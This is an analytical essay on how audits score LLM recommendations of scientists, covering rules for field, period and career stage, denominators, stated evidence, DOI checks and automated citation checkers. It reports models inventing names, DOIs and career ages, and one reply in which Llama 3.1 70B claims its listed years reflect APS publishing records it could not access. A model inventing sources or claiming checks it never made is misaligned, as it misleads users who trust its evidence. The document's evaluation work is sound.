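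Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues check a person's field against the single primary field that Semantic Scholar lists for them. If Semantic Scholar lists a neuroscientist under psychology, that person fails when the prompt asks for a biologist who works on neuroscience. The rule also ignores subfields, which makes it lenient. An astrophysicist passes when the prompt asks for an expert on condensed matter, since both belong to physics.

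The appendix to the same audit describes a different comparison, between the person's field in Semantic Scholar and the field the model gave. That would test whether the model described the person correctly, not whether the person fits the request. For example, a model that was asked for biologists and named a sociologist would pass if it called them a sociologist.

The hand check of 38 recommendations also covered field. The program accepted no wrong fields but missed half of the correct ones. Its accuracy was still 94.7% because most of the 38 cases were not matches and the program rejected them. These figures imply that the annotators found only four correct fields and the program recognised two of them. Four cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but they suggest that the published field scores may be too low.

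Barolo and colleagues do not score field separately. A name passes only if the model also supplies a real DOI for a paper by that person in that field, so a name may fail because of the DOI even if the person works in the field. Their best result, 28% for Llama 3 70B on condensed matter, is therefore not comparable with the field scores in the later audits.

### Years of activity

There are at least three ways to decide whether someone was active in a period such as 1950–1960. Let the period run from year a to year b, and let f and l be the years of the person's first and last papers.

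- **The career covers the period:** f ≤ a and l ≥ b.
- **The career overlaps the period:** f ≤ b and l ≥ a.
- **A paper falls within the period:** at least one paper appeared in a year from a to b.

Two authors show how much the choice matters.

| Papers | Career covers 1950–1960 | Career overlaps 1950–1960 | Paper within 1950–1960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in 1948 and 1962 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
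| Every year from 1955 to 1958 | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Overlap is the most lenient test, since anyone who passes either of the others also passes it. Coverage is a strange test of activity because an author can pass with no recorded work in the decade, while anyone who started in 1951 or stopped in 1959 fails. The physicist Enrico Fermi, who was still publishing in APS journals in the early 1950s but died in 1954, would fail.

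Barolo and colleagues nevertheless appear to use coverage. In the main text, they describe the test as whether the author was active during the period, which fits all three readings. But in the appendix, they explain that they work out an author's years of activity from publication dates and check that the requested period falls within them.

Espín-Noboa and Méndez require publications within the decade, which is the most sensible of the three rules, but the result still depends on what the database covers. For example, a Soviet physicist who published in Soviet journals throughout the 1950s and first appeared in an APS journal in 1965 would fail all three rules.

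### Career stage

The physics prompts specify "early-career" or "senior" scientists. Barolo and colleagues left these terms undefined to see how the models would interpret them. All three audits use roughly the same limits, counting a career age of at most 10 years as early-career and at least 20 years as senior. (Barolo and colleagues' main text gives the limits as under 10 and over 20, and their appendix defines senior as at most 20 years, presumably a misprint.) Someone with a career age of 15 years fits neither category, so they count as an error whichever one the prompt specified.

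The larger disagreement is about how to measure career age. Barolo and colleagues use two clocks, which they call "then" and "now". If T is the present year,

Career age by "then" = l − f

Career age by "now" = T − f

Espín-Noboa and Méndez measure career stage by the years between a scientist's first and last publications ("then"), while Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues count from the first publication to the present ("now"). A scientist who published only from 1990 to 1996 is early-career by "then" (six years) but senior by "now" (35 years, counting to 2025).

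A person's last paper can't be dated in the future, so their career age by "now" is at least as high as by "then". Anyone who is early-career by "now" is therefore also early-career by "then", which makes "now" the stricter clock for early-career requests. For senior requests, "then" is stricter, because anyone who is senior by "then" is also senior by "now".

The stricter clock also gives the more sensible answer in each case. The looser clock makes a physicist who published only from 1955 to 1958 early-career forever (by "then") and someone whose only paper dates from 1990 senior (by "now"). But neither clock shows whether someone is still working, so a person who published from 2016 to 2018 and then left research for a job at a bank is early-career by both.

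Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues complicate the check further by asking for junior or senior professors. "Junior professor" is a job title, and people usually publish for several years before they get the job. Someone who published a first paper as a doctoral student in 2012 and became a junior professor in 2020 would have a career age of 13 years in 2025, and so would be marked wrong as an answer to a request for junior professors. The senior category has no upper limit, so it is less likely to exclude people with the right title.

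### How gaps in the record change a career age

The APS data end in 2020, which shortens careers measured by "then". Anyone whose first APS paper appeared in 2010 or later has a career of at most ten years in these data and counts as early-career, even if they have published ever since and had been working for 15 years by 2025. Nobody who started after 2000 can count as senior.

"Now" doesn't depend on the last paper, so it avoids this problem, though the data still lack the newest early-career physicists.

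If a database lacks a scientist's early papers, their career can look much shorter than it is by either measure. Suppose a physicist published in European journals from 1990 and first appeared in an APS journal in 2016. Based on APS data alone, this person would have a career age of at most four years by "then" and nine by "now", and would count as early-career after 35 years of research.

Barolo and colleagues give conflicting accounts of which dates they used. The main text refers to publication histories in OpenAlex, but the appendix refers to APS records. APS records omit papers in other journals, so they can make a career look shorter than it is. OpenAlex would largely solve this problem because it covers those journals too. However, it can merge the profiles of people with the same name, and an older namesake's papers can make a doctoral student look like a senior scientist.

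### All names or only the real ones

Once the program has tested each name, the evaluator has to choose a denominator. Suppose a model names ten physicists for the 1950s, of whom eight are real and four were active in that decade. The score is 4/10, or 40%, over all names. As a conditional score, computed only over the real ones, it is 4/8, or 50%. For any single reply,

Score over all names = existence score × conditional score

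In the example, that is 80% × 50% = 40%. The score over all names is closer to what a user cares about, which is how many suggestions are usable. The conditional score is better for finding out what went wrong, because it separates poorly chosen real people from invented names.

Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues use conditional scores. Barolo and colleagues do not state their denominator, but it can be worked out from the figures for Mixtral. In Mixtral's one list of early-career physicists, 20% of the names exist and 20% are early-career by "then", which fits a list of ten with two real names. A conditional score would cover only the two real people and could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so the 20% early-career figure must be a share of all ten names.

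Espín-Noboa and Méndez don't state their denominator either. They note that five models score higher for period than for existence, and suggest that "among the few factual authors" most were active at the right time. From that wording, the period score seems to cover only authors who exist. The higher period scores are weak evidence for this, because the existence score averages over every task, including the difficult requests for statistical twins, while the period score comes from only two prompts.

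Attribute scores from the different audits are therefore not directly comparable. Dividing Barolo and colleagues' figures by the existence score gives an approximate conditional score, but averaging over replies can distort the result. Suppose two replies list ten names each. In the first, all ten are real and five are from the right period. In the second, only two are real, and both are from the right period. The conditional scores are 50% and 100%, which average 75%, but dividing the average score over all names (35%) by the average existence score (60%) gives only 58%.

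A reply with no real names has no conditional score, so it would drop out of the average. This matters most when the prompt asks for one person, because one invented name then removes the whole reply.

### Results for period

In the first audit, 56% of the names that Llama 3 70B gave for the two decades belonged to people who passed the test for the period. Another 35% belonged to real physicists whose recorded careers didn't fit, and the remaining 9% were missing from the record. The conditional score, which is the share of existing names (91% of the total) that passed, is about 62%.

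The table shows results for each decade. The figures for only real names come from dividing by the existence score, and a dash means there were no replies to score.

| Model | 1950s, all names | 1950s, real names only | 2000s, all names | 2000s, real names only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27% | 27% | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 54% | – | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70% | 78% | – | – |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 62% | 69% | 30% | 43% |
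| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 49% | 67% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52% | 55% | 57% | 61% |

Every physicist Llama 3 8B named for the 1950s exists, but only about a quarter passed the check. Barolo and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of poor reasoning about time. Some of the failures probably come from the scoring rule instead. If a career had to cover the whole period, many of those who failed may have been active in the 1950s but started after 1950 or stopped before 1960.

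Llama 3.1 70B appears in both physics audits, so its scores give a rough idea of the new rule's effect. It scored 54% for period in the first audit, or about 57% when counting only real names, and 79% in Espín-Noboa and Méndez's audit. They also changed the prompt and the temperature, so the new rule may not explain the whole difference, but requiring only one paper in the decade instead of coverage of the decade should raise the score considerably.

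### Results for career stage

The choice of how to count years affects career stage even more. These are Barolo and colleagues' scores across all names. Gemma 2 is missing because it refused to answer.

| Model | Early-career by "then" | Early-career by "now" | Senior by "then" | Senior by "now" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 68% | 10% | 77% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 0% | – | – |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20% | 0% | 60% | 90% |
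| Llama 3 70B | 0% | 0% | 63% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% | 3% | 50% | 72% |

Llama 3 8B is almost as good at naming early-career physicists as senior ones when career stage is measured by "then", with a gap of 9 points, but the gap is 80 points when it is measured by "now". Barolo and colleagues conclude that this model found the highest share of genuinely early-career scholars. Their conclusion holds by both measures, although the share is one name in ten by "now".

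Because anyone who is early-career by "now" is also early-career by "then", the figures show what happened to the rest. Out of every 100 names that Llama 3 8B gave for early-career physicists:

- 22 were not in the record.
- 10 belonged to people who had published for more than ten years.
- 58 belonged to people with short publishing careers that had begun more than ten years ago.
- 10 belonged to people who were early-career by both clocks.

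Some of the 58 may match real people only by chance. Databases contain many authors who published for only a few years, so an invented name may well match one of them, and "then" would count this as a correct answer. The names that Llama 3 8B gave had an average career of 4.4 years in the record and more publications than only about 21% of APS authors. Both figures are consistent with chance matches, but also with real physicists who left the field early.

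### Attributes are harder than existence

In the later audits, models were better at naming real scientists than at naming ones who fit the request. The 22 models that Espín-Noboa and Méndez tested averaged about 82% for existence, 77% for period, 53% for field and 49% for career stage. Scores for field were particularly low in physics education. Scores for period were similar for the 1950s and the 2000s.

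All but one of the models averaged between 42% and 56% on career stage. These averages probably combine good results on senior requests with poor results on early-career ones, since Espín-Noboa and Méndez find that models are much more accurate on senior requests. A model that named only veterans, whatever the prompt asked for, would score 100% on senior requests and 0% on early-career ones, for an average of 50%, so a score in this range need not reflect mediocre knowledge of career lengths.

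The exception is OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which scored 81%. It also had the lowest validity of the 22 models, with usable lists for only 43% of requests. If it answered mostly the senior requests, that alone could explain the high score. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues also found that, among their 43 models, the few with very high scores for field, career stage and location tended to have low validity or many refusals. They suspect that these scores reflect which requests the models answered rather than better knowledge.

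Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues also estimated how much each part of the prompt matters, using a regression that holds the other parts and the model constant. Asking for senior instead of junior professors raises the score for career stage by about 33 points. Longer lists lower the scores:

| Compared with asking for one person | Field | Career stage | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for ten people | −42 points | −13 points | −22 points |

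Most of the fall for field comes when the prompt asks for five people instead of one, a drop of 30 points. For career stage, the drop is only about 1 point.

The location score depends heavily on the country in the prompt. Compared with Germany, it is about 18 points higher for Japan and 30 points lower for Ecuador. Some people may be wrongly counted as mismatches, such as a professor in Quito who wrote their most recent paper during a year in Madrid. The hand check doesn't show how common such errors are, because the annotators checked the institution's name instead of the country.

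These scores are conditional, so invented names shouldn't affect them directly. But an invented name that happens to match a real person is scored using that person's field, career stage and country. About 31% of the scholars in the Semantic Scholar data are biologists and 5% are sociologists. If these matches were spread evenly across the data, an invented biologist would fail the field test 69% of the time and an invented sociologist 95% of the time.

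Some apparent mistakes about real people's fields may therefore involve invented people whom the existence check missed. Biology, the largest discipline, has the highest field score, which fits this explanation. However, physics has the lowest score despite having more than twice as many scholars as sociology, so chance matches can't be the whole explanation. Physics education is one of the two physics subfields in the prompts, and Semantic Scholar may list some of its researchers under another discipline.

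## A correct match and the model's own evidence for it

Barolo and colleagues required supporting details with many of the names, such as years of activity or career age, but the checks on field, period and career stage don't cover them. These details are the model's stated evidence that a name fits, and they can be false even when the name is right. A user who can't search the APS data has little else to go on when judging the name.

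### Three comparisons

An answer of this kind involves a request, a record and a statement by the model, so there are three comparisons to make:

- **Attribute match** compares the request with the record. Does the person have the requested attribute, according to the database?
- **Fit to the request** compares the request with the statement. If the stated evidence were true, would the person qualify?
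- **Truth of the stated evidence** compares the record with the statement. Does the database agree with what the model stated?

Suppose a user asks for physicists who were active from 1950 to 1960. The model names someone whose papers run from 1961 to 1990 and adds "active 1950–1960". The person published nothing in the requested period, so the attribute match fails and the stated years are false. The answer still looks right because those years fit the request.

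The table adds other cases. It follows the coverage rule that Barolo and colleagues appear to use, which requires a career to cover the whole period. Stated years fit the request if they fall within the period, and are true if they fall within the recorded career.

| Papers in the record | Stated years | Attribute match | Fits the request | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961–1990 | 1950–1960 | No | Yes | No |
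| 1961–1990 | 1961–1990 | No | No | Yes |
| 1940–1975 | 1950–1960 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1940–1975 | 1930–1980 | Yes | No | No |
| 1925–1954 | 1950–1954 | No | Yes | Yes |

The two answers about the physicist who started in 1961 get the same score for attribute match, but a user can see that the model has named the wrong person only from the answer that says "active 1961–1990", not from the one that says "active 1950–1960".

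In the last row, as with Enrico Fermi, the answer is wrong only because of the coverage rule. An earlier run of the physics audit, reported in Barolo's (2024) master's thesis, *Auditing Open-Source LLM for Academic Author Search*, used a looser rule that accepted anyone with at least one paper in the decade. Of the names that Llama 3 8B gave for the 1950s, 69% passed in that run, compared with 27% in the later audit. The names and the database also differed, so the rule may not account for the whole gap.

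If a person's career covers the requested period, any stated years within that period must be true. When a model's stated years always fall within the period, they can therefore be false only for people who have already failed the attribute match, so checking the years as well adds very little.

### Why the stated years repeat the request

The prompt's request for each scientist's "years of activity during the specified period" encourages models to stay within that period. If the user specifies 1950–1960, the correct answer for a physicist who published from 1940 to 1975 is also 1950–1960. A model that has learned the physicist's career dates will therefore give the same answer as one that copies the two years from the prompt.

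Barolo and colleagues print one full reply, in which Llama 3.1 70B lists 17 physicists for the 1950s. It gives the years 1950–1960 for fifteen of them, including Murray Gell-Mann, who didn't finish his doctorate until 1951. The exceptions are Fermi (1950–1954) and Ernest Lawrence (1950–1958), who both died in the last year given. The model seems to have started from the requested years and shortened them to account for these two deaths.

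Below the list, the model said that the years show when each physicist was "actively publishing in APS journals". It had no access to those journals or to any database, so it could not have made the check that this statement implies.

A better prompt would ask for the years of each person's first and last papers, without limiting them to the period. The correct answer would differ from person to person, so copying would usually produce a false one. Career age is harder to copy because the prompt contains no number. But "senior" suggests a large number and "early-career" a small one, so a model can still produce a plausible age without knowing anything about the person.

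### The measures for period

Barolo and colleagues call their attribute match for period "Match". They add three measures of the stated years, marked "(txt)", whose names differ between the main text and the appendix. In the main text, "In" means that the stated years fall within the requested period, "Out" that they fall outside it, and "Over" that they overlap with it. In the appendix, "Cross" means that the years overlap with the period, and "Over" that they exceed it. For Llama 3 70B, the average is 73% for overlapping and 10% for exceeding, so a reader who uses the wrong definition of "Over" will badly misread the results.

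The table uses the names from the appendix.

| Model | Decade | Match | In | Cross | Over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1950s | 27% | 27% | 55% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1950s | 54% | 46% | 73% | 5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1950s | 70% | 40% | 90% | 10% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1950s | 62% | 38% | 71% | 0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2000s | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1950s | 45% | 39% | 69% | 15% |
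| Llama 3 70B | 2000s | 67% | 62% | 77% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1950s | 52% | 46% | 69% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2000s | 57% | 56% | 66% | 8% |

Gemma 2 gave the same names for the 1950s every time, and its scores are consistent with a list of ten. According to the record, seven of the ten people were active in the period. The years the model stated counted as "In" for four people and overlapped the period for nine. So at least three of the seven correct names came with years that did not count as "In".

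Whether those years were false depends on what the program compared them with. If it compared them with the request, the model may have given a longer stretch of a career, such as 1945–1970, and all of those years could be true. If it compared them with the record, some of the stated years fell outside the person's publishing career and were false.

Both the main text and the appendix describe a comparison with the request, but a simple comparison could not have produced the published numbers. The README of the public code repository, CSHVienna's *LLMScholarBench*, lists factuality checks for author, field, epoch and seniority but doesn't define them, so anyone who needs the exact rule has to look in the analysis scripts.

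The reply from Llama 3.1 70B is one reason. All 17 of its stated ranges lie within 1950–1960, so it would score 100% on such a comparison. But the model scored 46% on average for that decade, with a standard deviation of 11 points between replies. The one reply that Barolo and colleagues printed would be about five standard deviations above that average.

The other reason is that "In" is no higher than Match in any of the nine rows. A model can easily state 1950–1960 for someone who wasn't active then, like the physicist in the example who started in 1961. If the program ignored the record, "In" should sometimes exceed Match, especially when Match is as low as 27%.

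The record must therefore affect the "In" score. Perhaps the program tests whether the stated years lie within the person's recorded career. A model that repeated the request would then get the same score for "In" as for Match, and the two scores are within eight points of each other in seven of the nine rows. But this explanation also has a problem, because everyone in the printed reply was a working physicist in the 1950s. Nearly all of that model's stated years should at least overlap with the recorded careers, and only 69% do. Some names may have matched the wrong person's profile.

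Because the rule is unclear, these figures are poor evidence of how often the models made up years.

### The measures for career stage

For career stage, Barolo and colleagues check whether the career age given by the model matches the person's actual career age in the record, counted either to the last paper ("then") or to the present ("now"). The table shows these scores beside those for attribute match.

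| Model | Request | Then | Then (txt) | Now | Now (txt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Early-career | 68% | 68% | 10% | 10% |
| Llama 3 8B | Senior | 77% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Early-career | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Early-career | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Senior | 60% | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Llama 3 70B | Early-career | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | Senior | 63% | 63% | 76% | 76% |
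| Llama 3.1 70B | Early-career | 33% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Senior | 50% | 2% | 72% | 4% |

"Matches" can't mean the two numbers are equal. In Mixtral's single list of senior physicists, 60% of the names pass "Then (txt)" and 90% pass "Now (txt)", so at least half pass both. The model gave only one number for each person, and that number can equal both career ages only if the person's last paper appeared in the present year. This is very unlikely to be true of half the list.

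The scores make more sense if a name passes when the recorded and stated career ages both fall in the requested stage. A senior physicist with a recorded career of 22 years would then pass even if the model stated 60 years. On this reading, the measure would show whether the model's number fits the request but reveal almost nothing about whether the number is true.

It would also make the zeros very strange. To score 0%, Llama 3 8B would have to list real senior physicists as senior and never give any of them a career age of 20 or more. Barolo and colleagues treat the low scores as a failure to support claims with evidence, but it's more likely that the program couldn't read the career ages, perhaps because the model wrote something like "40+" instead of a plain number.

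The scores support this explanation. With one exception, the "(txt)" score either equals the attribute match score or is close to zero. If the models were giving inaccurate ages, more scores should fall in between.

The results for Llama 3.1 70B are especially revealing. Its "Now (txt)" score for senior physicists averages 4%, with a standard deviation of 16 points. Those are the figures one would expect if about one reply in 20 scored 72%, the model's usual score for attribute match, and all the others scored zero:

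Mean = 0.05 × 72% = 3.6%

Standard deviation = 72% × √(0.05 × 0.95) = 15.7%

If the model had instead given an acceptable age for an occasional name in every list, the scores would be much closer together. The program seems to have been able to read the ages in only a few replies. Llama 3.1 70B's overall scores by "then", 41% for attribute match and 1% with the stated age included, are therefore weak evidence that its career ages were false.

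### How far the stated career ages were from the record

Barolo's thesis provides a more direct test. It covers four of the six models, which Barolo queried from 19 September to 3 October 2024 with nearly the same prompt. For each scientist, Barolo subtracted the recorded career age, measured by "then", from the age the model stated. Gemma 2 gave no usable answers to these requests. The averages for the other three models, in years, were:

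| Model | Early-career requests | Senior requests | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | −15.5 | +40.3 | +2.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | −12.7 | +30.8 | +9.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | −14.8 | +20.3 | +2.8 |

Since a recorded career can't be shorter than zero years, these figures imply that the ages Llama 3 8B stated for senior physicists averaged at least 40. So about two months before the main audit began, the model was giving readable ages far above the limit of 20. Its answers could have changed in the meantime, as the names on its lists did, but a problem with the format seems a more likely explanation for the zeros.

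The overall averages are misleading. The average error of 2.8 years is small only because large errors in opposite directions mostly cancel out. Averaging the absolute errors would have avoided this.

Barolo concludes that the models underestimate the career ages of early-career scientists and overestimate those of senior ones. Part of the overestimate may come from the end date used to calculate career age. Suppose a physicist published from 1950 to 1985. Their career age is 35 if counted to their last publication ("then") but 74 if counted to 2024 ("now"). A model that correctly counted to the present would appear to overestimate by 39 years if scored against the "then" figure.

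The same explanation doesn't work for early-career requests, because counting to the present would make the recorded ages even higher and the models' errors even larger. But some of those names may be invented and match a veteran's by chance. The program would then have compared the low age the model stated for an invented person with the veteran's career.

The ages the model states seem to depend more on the request than on the person. When the prompt asks for early-career scientists, the model gives low ages for the people it names, including those who have published for decades.

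### What the later audits check

Espín-Noboa and Méndez dropped the comparison with stated evidence, and none of their nine metrics covers it. Dropping it avoids the confusing "(txt)" measures and the problem of unreadable ages. It also means a model gets the same score for correctly naming a physicist whether the paper or the years it supplies are real or made up.

They also tested Gemini models with web search, and one advantage they mention is that search can make the origin of information explicit. But their metrics don't test whether the pages a model finds support its choice of names, so a model could find a better source for the same list without changing its factuality score.

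Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues ask for a web address for each person, but a match in their databases doesn't depend on it. A biologist would pass the checks on existence and field even if the address led to someone else's university profile or an error page.

That audit's appendix does test statements against the record, by comparing stated and recorded fields. Testing the links in the same way would mean opening each one, confirming that it is about the right person and checking whether it supports the claim. A model that answers "N/A" has declined to give a source, so that answer should count separately from a false source.

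### True claims and claims with a source

A year or a career age is another claim about the person. A paper or a web page is a source, so it raises the question of attribution, meaning whether it supports the claim. An answer doesn't need a supporting source to be correct, and having one doesn't guarantee that it is.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin et al., 2023) introduces Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), a way to judge whether a source supports a model's statement. Annotators first decide whether they can understand the statement in its context. If they can, they decide whether the source supports all of the information in it. The basic test is whether a reader would agree with a sentence of the form "According to this source, ...".

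Under AIS, annotators don't judge whether the source is right. Suppose a database has merged two physicists who share a name into one profile, which lists papers from 1952 to 2015. The younger physicist started publishing in 1990. If a model's answer cites the profile for the claim that the younger physicist was publishing in the 1950s, the claim is attributable but false. If the answer instead cites a page about that physicist's teaching awards for the claim that they started publishing in 1990, the claim is true but not attributable to that page.

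An AIS score would therefore complement the attribute match in an audit of scholars but couldn't replace it. The score would show whether the linked source supports the recommendation, but the audit would still need the attribute match to check whether the recommendation was right.

A source can support a model's claim even if the model did not use it to produce that claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat et al., 2024) examines models that answer with the help of retrieved documents. It distinguishes correct citations, which support the statement, from faithful ones, which the model relied on. A model may answer from what it learned in training and then cite a document that happens to agree. In the paper's experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

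An evaluator can test whether a model relied on a document by changing the document and asking again. Suppose a page gives a physicist's career as 1945–1980, and a model cites it for the claim that the physicist was active in the 1950s. The evaluator could change the dates on the page to 1961–1990. If the model gives the same answer and cites the same page, it probably wasn't relying on the page.

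Whether a model relied on the source it cites hardly matters to a user who checks every link, because a matching source supports the claim however the model arrived at it. It matters more to someone who checks a few links and trusts the rest. If the model names people from memory and looks for sources afterwards, links that support its claims about famous physicists don't show that it will be right about obscure ones, for whom its memory is probably worse.

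The six models in the first audit ran without web search, so they couldn't have relied, in Wallat and colleagues' sense, on any paper they cited. Their prompt nevertheless included an instruction to verify that each scientist met the criteria. Gemma 2's responses disclosed this limitation more openly than the other models' did, and some of its refusals included the explanation that it could not "directly access and search real-time information, including publication databases".

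## Checking references attributed to a person

When a model names a scientist, the most useful evidence it can give is a paper, because anyone can look it up. But a reference can lead to a real paper by somebody else, or credit a real scientist with a paper that doesn't exist, so checking only that the paper or the scientist exists isn't always enough.

### Five checks

A full check of a reference has five steps:

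1. **The identifier resolves.** The DOI, or another code such as a PubMed number, leads to a publication.
2. **The details agree.** The title, authors, year and venue (the journal or conference) match the publication's record.
3. **The named person is an author.** This means the person the model recommended, not a namesake.
4. **The work belongs to the requested field.**
5. **The text supports the claim.** This is the question of attribution, and someone has to read the paper to answer it.

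Suppose a model recommends the made-up physicist Tomasine Veldrup as an expert on condensed matter and gives this reference:

> T. Veldrup, "Phonon Drag in Layered Oxides", *Physical Review B*, 2004. DOI: 10.1119/1.1937646

The DOI resolves, so the reference passes the first check. But it leads to a two-page piece by Hebel (1961) in the *American Journal of Physics*. The author, year and journal all differ from those in the reference, so the reference fails the second check. A program that tested only whether DOIs resolve would accept it.

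The DOI's prefix, the part before the slash, is a clue because it identifies the organisation that registered the DOI. The prefix 10.1119 belongs to the American Association of Physics Teachers, while the APS, which publishes *Physical Review B*, uses 10.1103.

If the model had recommended Veldrup but described Hebel's article accurately, the reference would pass the second check and fail the third. Failing the first check is weaker evidence that a reference was invented, because many older works have no DOI and a model can get one digit of a DOI wrong. When a reference fails the first check, the checker has to search for the title.

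### DOIs in the first physics audit

In their field task, Barolo and colleagues ask for only a name and a DOI, so there is no title or year to compare. The table shows how many of the DOIs exist and how many answers give a real DOI for a paper by the named person in the requested field. A dash means there were no replies to score.

| Model | Condensed matter: DOI exists | Condensed matter: all conditions | Physics education: DOI exists | Physics education: all conditions |
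|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | – | 81% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | – | – | 0% | 0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 86% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 86% | 28% | 69% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 16% | 66% | 1% |

Averaged over the two fields, 95% of the DOIs from Llama 3 8B existed, but essentially none met all the conditions. Most of the names it gave were real too, so it mostly paired real physicists with real papers that weren't by them or from the field.

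Llama 3 8B had probably learned real DOIs without learning whose papers they were, because guessing is unlikely to produce so many working DOIs. A model could try to assemble an APS DOI from the journal, the volume and a page or article number, but if papers averaged five pages, a guessed page number would be the first page of a paper only about one time in five. The evidence comes from only a few different lists, though, because the model often repeated itself.

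The joint score doesn't show which condition failed. Barolo's thesis, which covers the earlier run, counts the DOIs that survive each step. These are averages per reply:

| Model and field | DOIs given | In OpenAlex | In the APS data | By the named person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, condensed matter | 16.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B, physics education | 10.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, physics education | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |
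| Mixtral 8x7B, condensed matter | 10.9 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 0.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, physics education | 20.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B, condensed matter | 32.8 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3 70B, physics education | 16.2 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 0.1 |

Most of the real DOIs fail the authorship check. Even for Llama 3 70B, only one in five of the APS papers on condensed matter was by the person named. The thesis also reports how many papers belonged to the requested field, but for condensed matter the figure is zero for every model. Condensed matter is the largest field in the APS data, so the field test probably wasn't working in that run.

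Gemma 2 gave the same DOI, 10.1119/1.1991771, for every physics education researcher it named. Barolo and colleagues describe it as well formed but matching no real publication. However, its prefix belongs to the physics teachers' association, so the program may have rejected it only because the APS data don't include that publisher's journals. In the earlier run, Gemma 2 also repeated a single DOI ten times. That DOI was in OpenAlex but not in the APS data, and none of the ten people had written the paper it identified. The thesis doesn't print this DOI, so it may have been different from the one above.

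It is also unclear what the program counted as a DOI. Barolo and colleagues write that Mixtral returned "10.1103" for condensed matter and "10.1119" for physics education, which are bare prefixes. If the program had accepted those, Mixtral's 86% would be meaningless. This is unlikely, because in the earlier run described in the thesis, nearly all of the DOIs in each Mixtral reply differed from one another, and about 70% of those for condensed matter led to papers, so they must have been complete. Barolo and colleagues probably shortened them in the text. But the sample DOI in their printed prompt has no slash, unlike the one in the thesis, so some models may have copied a faulty format. Settling this would require the raw replies.

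### How automatic checkers work

A reference checker first splits each reference into title, authors, year, venue and identifier, then looks for a matching record. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) looks up any DOI in Crossref, a registry of DOIs for scholarly works, and searches for the title in Semantic Scholar and Crossref, taking up to five candidates from each. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) uses OpenAlex. If a reference has no DOI, its checker takes the ten best results for the title and picks one by comparing titles, first authors and years.

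The program also needs a rule for how similar two titles must be. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, use

Similarity = 1 − d ÷ (length of the longer title)

where d is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other. They flag a reference if no title in their databases scores at least 0.9. Suppose a model cites "Phonon Drag in Layered Oxides" (29 characters) and the real title is "Phonon Drag in Layered Oxides: A Review" (39 characters). The similarity is 1 − 10/39 = 0.74, so the program flags a real paper because of a missing subtitle. If the record instead contained only "Phonon Drag in Layered Oxides II", the similarity would be 0.91 and the program would accept a different paper.

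Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, combines three comparisons:

Score = 60 × T + 20 × A + 20 × Y

T is the number of words the two titles share divided by the number of distinct words in the two titles combined, A is the overlap between the authors' surnames, and Y is the agreement between the years. A reference is "confirmed" if it scores at least 80 and "probable" if it scores 65 to 79. The missing subtitle lowers the score less here, since T is 5/7 and the total is 83 if the authors and year are right. But a reference with the exact title, the right year and entirely wrong authors scores 60 + 0 + 20 = 80, which is also "confirmed". This scoring may be acceptable for finding papers that don't exist, but it can't show whether a particular person wrote a paper.

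### False alarms

A checker can flag a real reference for several reasons. The database may lack the work, or list the published version when the model cited the preprint. Some references may be news articles or reports, which scholarly indexes don't cover. The program may also misread the reference. Sakai and colleagues, for example, first convert PDF files to text, which introduces errors.

Legal citations need a different record. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) checks them against CourtListener, a database of court decisions, and labels those it can't find "unverifiable" instead of "fabricated".

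Rechecks suggest that false alarms are common enough to matter. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, human reviewers looked at 100 citations and agreed with 97% of the program's "existing" verdicts but only 88% of its "fabricated" ones. Naser used a language model with web search to recheck 75 references that the program had labelled hallucinated, and 8 turned out to be real, as did 71 of 75 "probable" matches. Naser's published rates count these probable matches as hallucinated because they use the stricter threshold of 80.

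False alarms cause more trouble when most references are genuine, as in published papers. Suppose a checker wrongly flags 1% of real references. A paper with 42 references, about the average in Sakai and colleagues' sample, would have a 34% chance (1 − 0.99⁴²) of at least one false alarm even if every reference were real.

Sakai and colleagues checked the 2,950 papers they had flagged by hand and confirmed an invented reference in only 295. Papers with more flagged references were more likely to contain an invented one (5% of papers with one flag, compared with 61% of those with four). According to *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for comparing automated reference checkers, the machine learning conference ICLR rejected papers with confirmed hallucinated references in 2026 but also reported a significant false-positive rate for its own checker.

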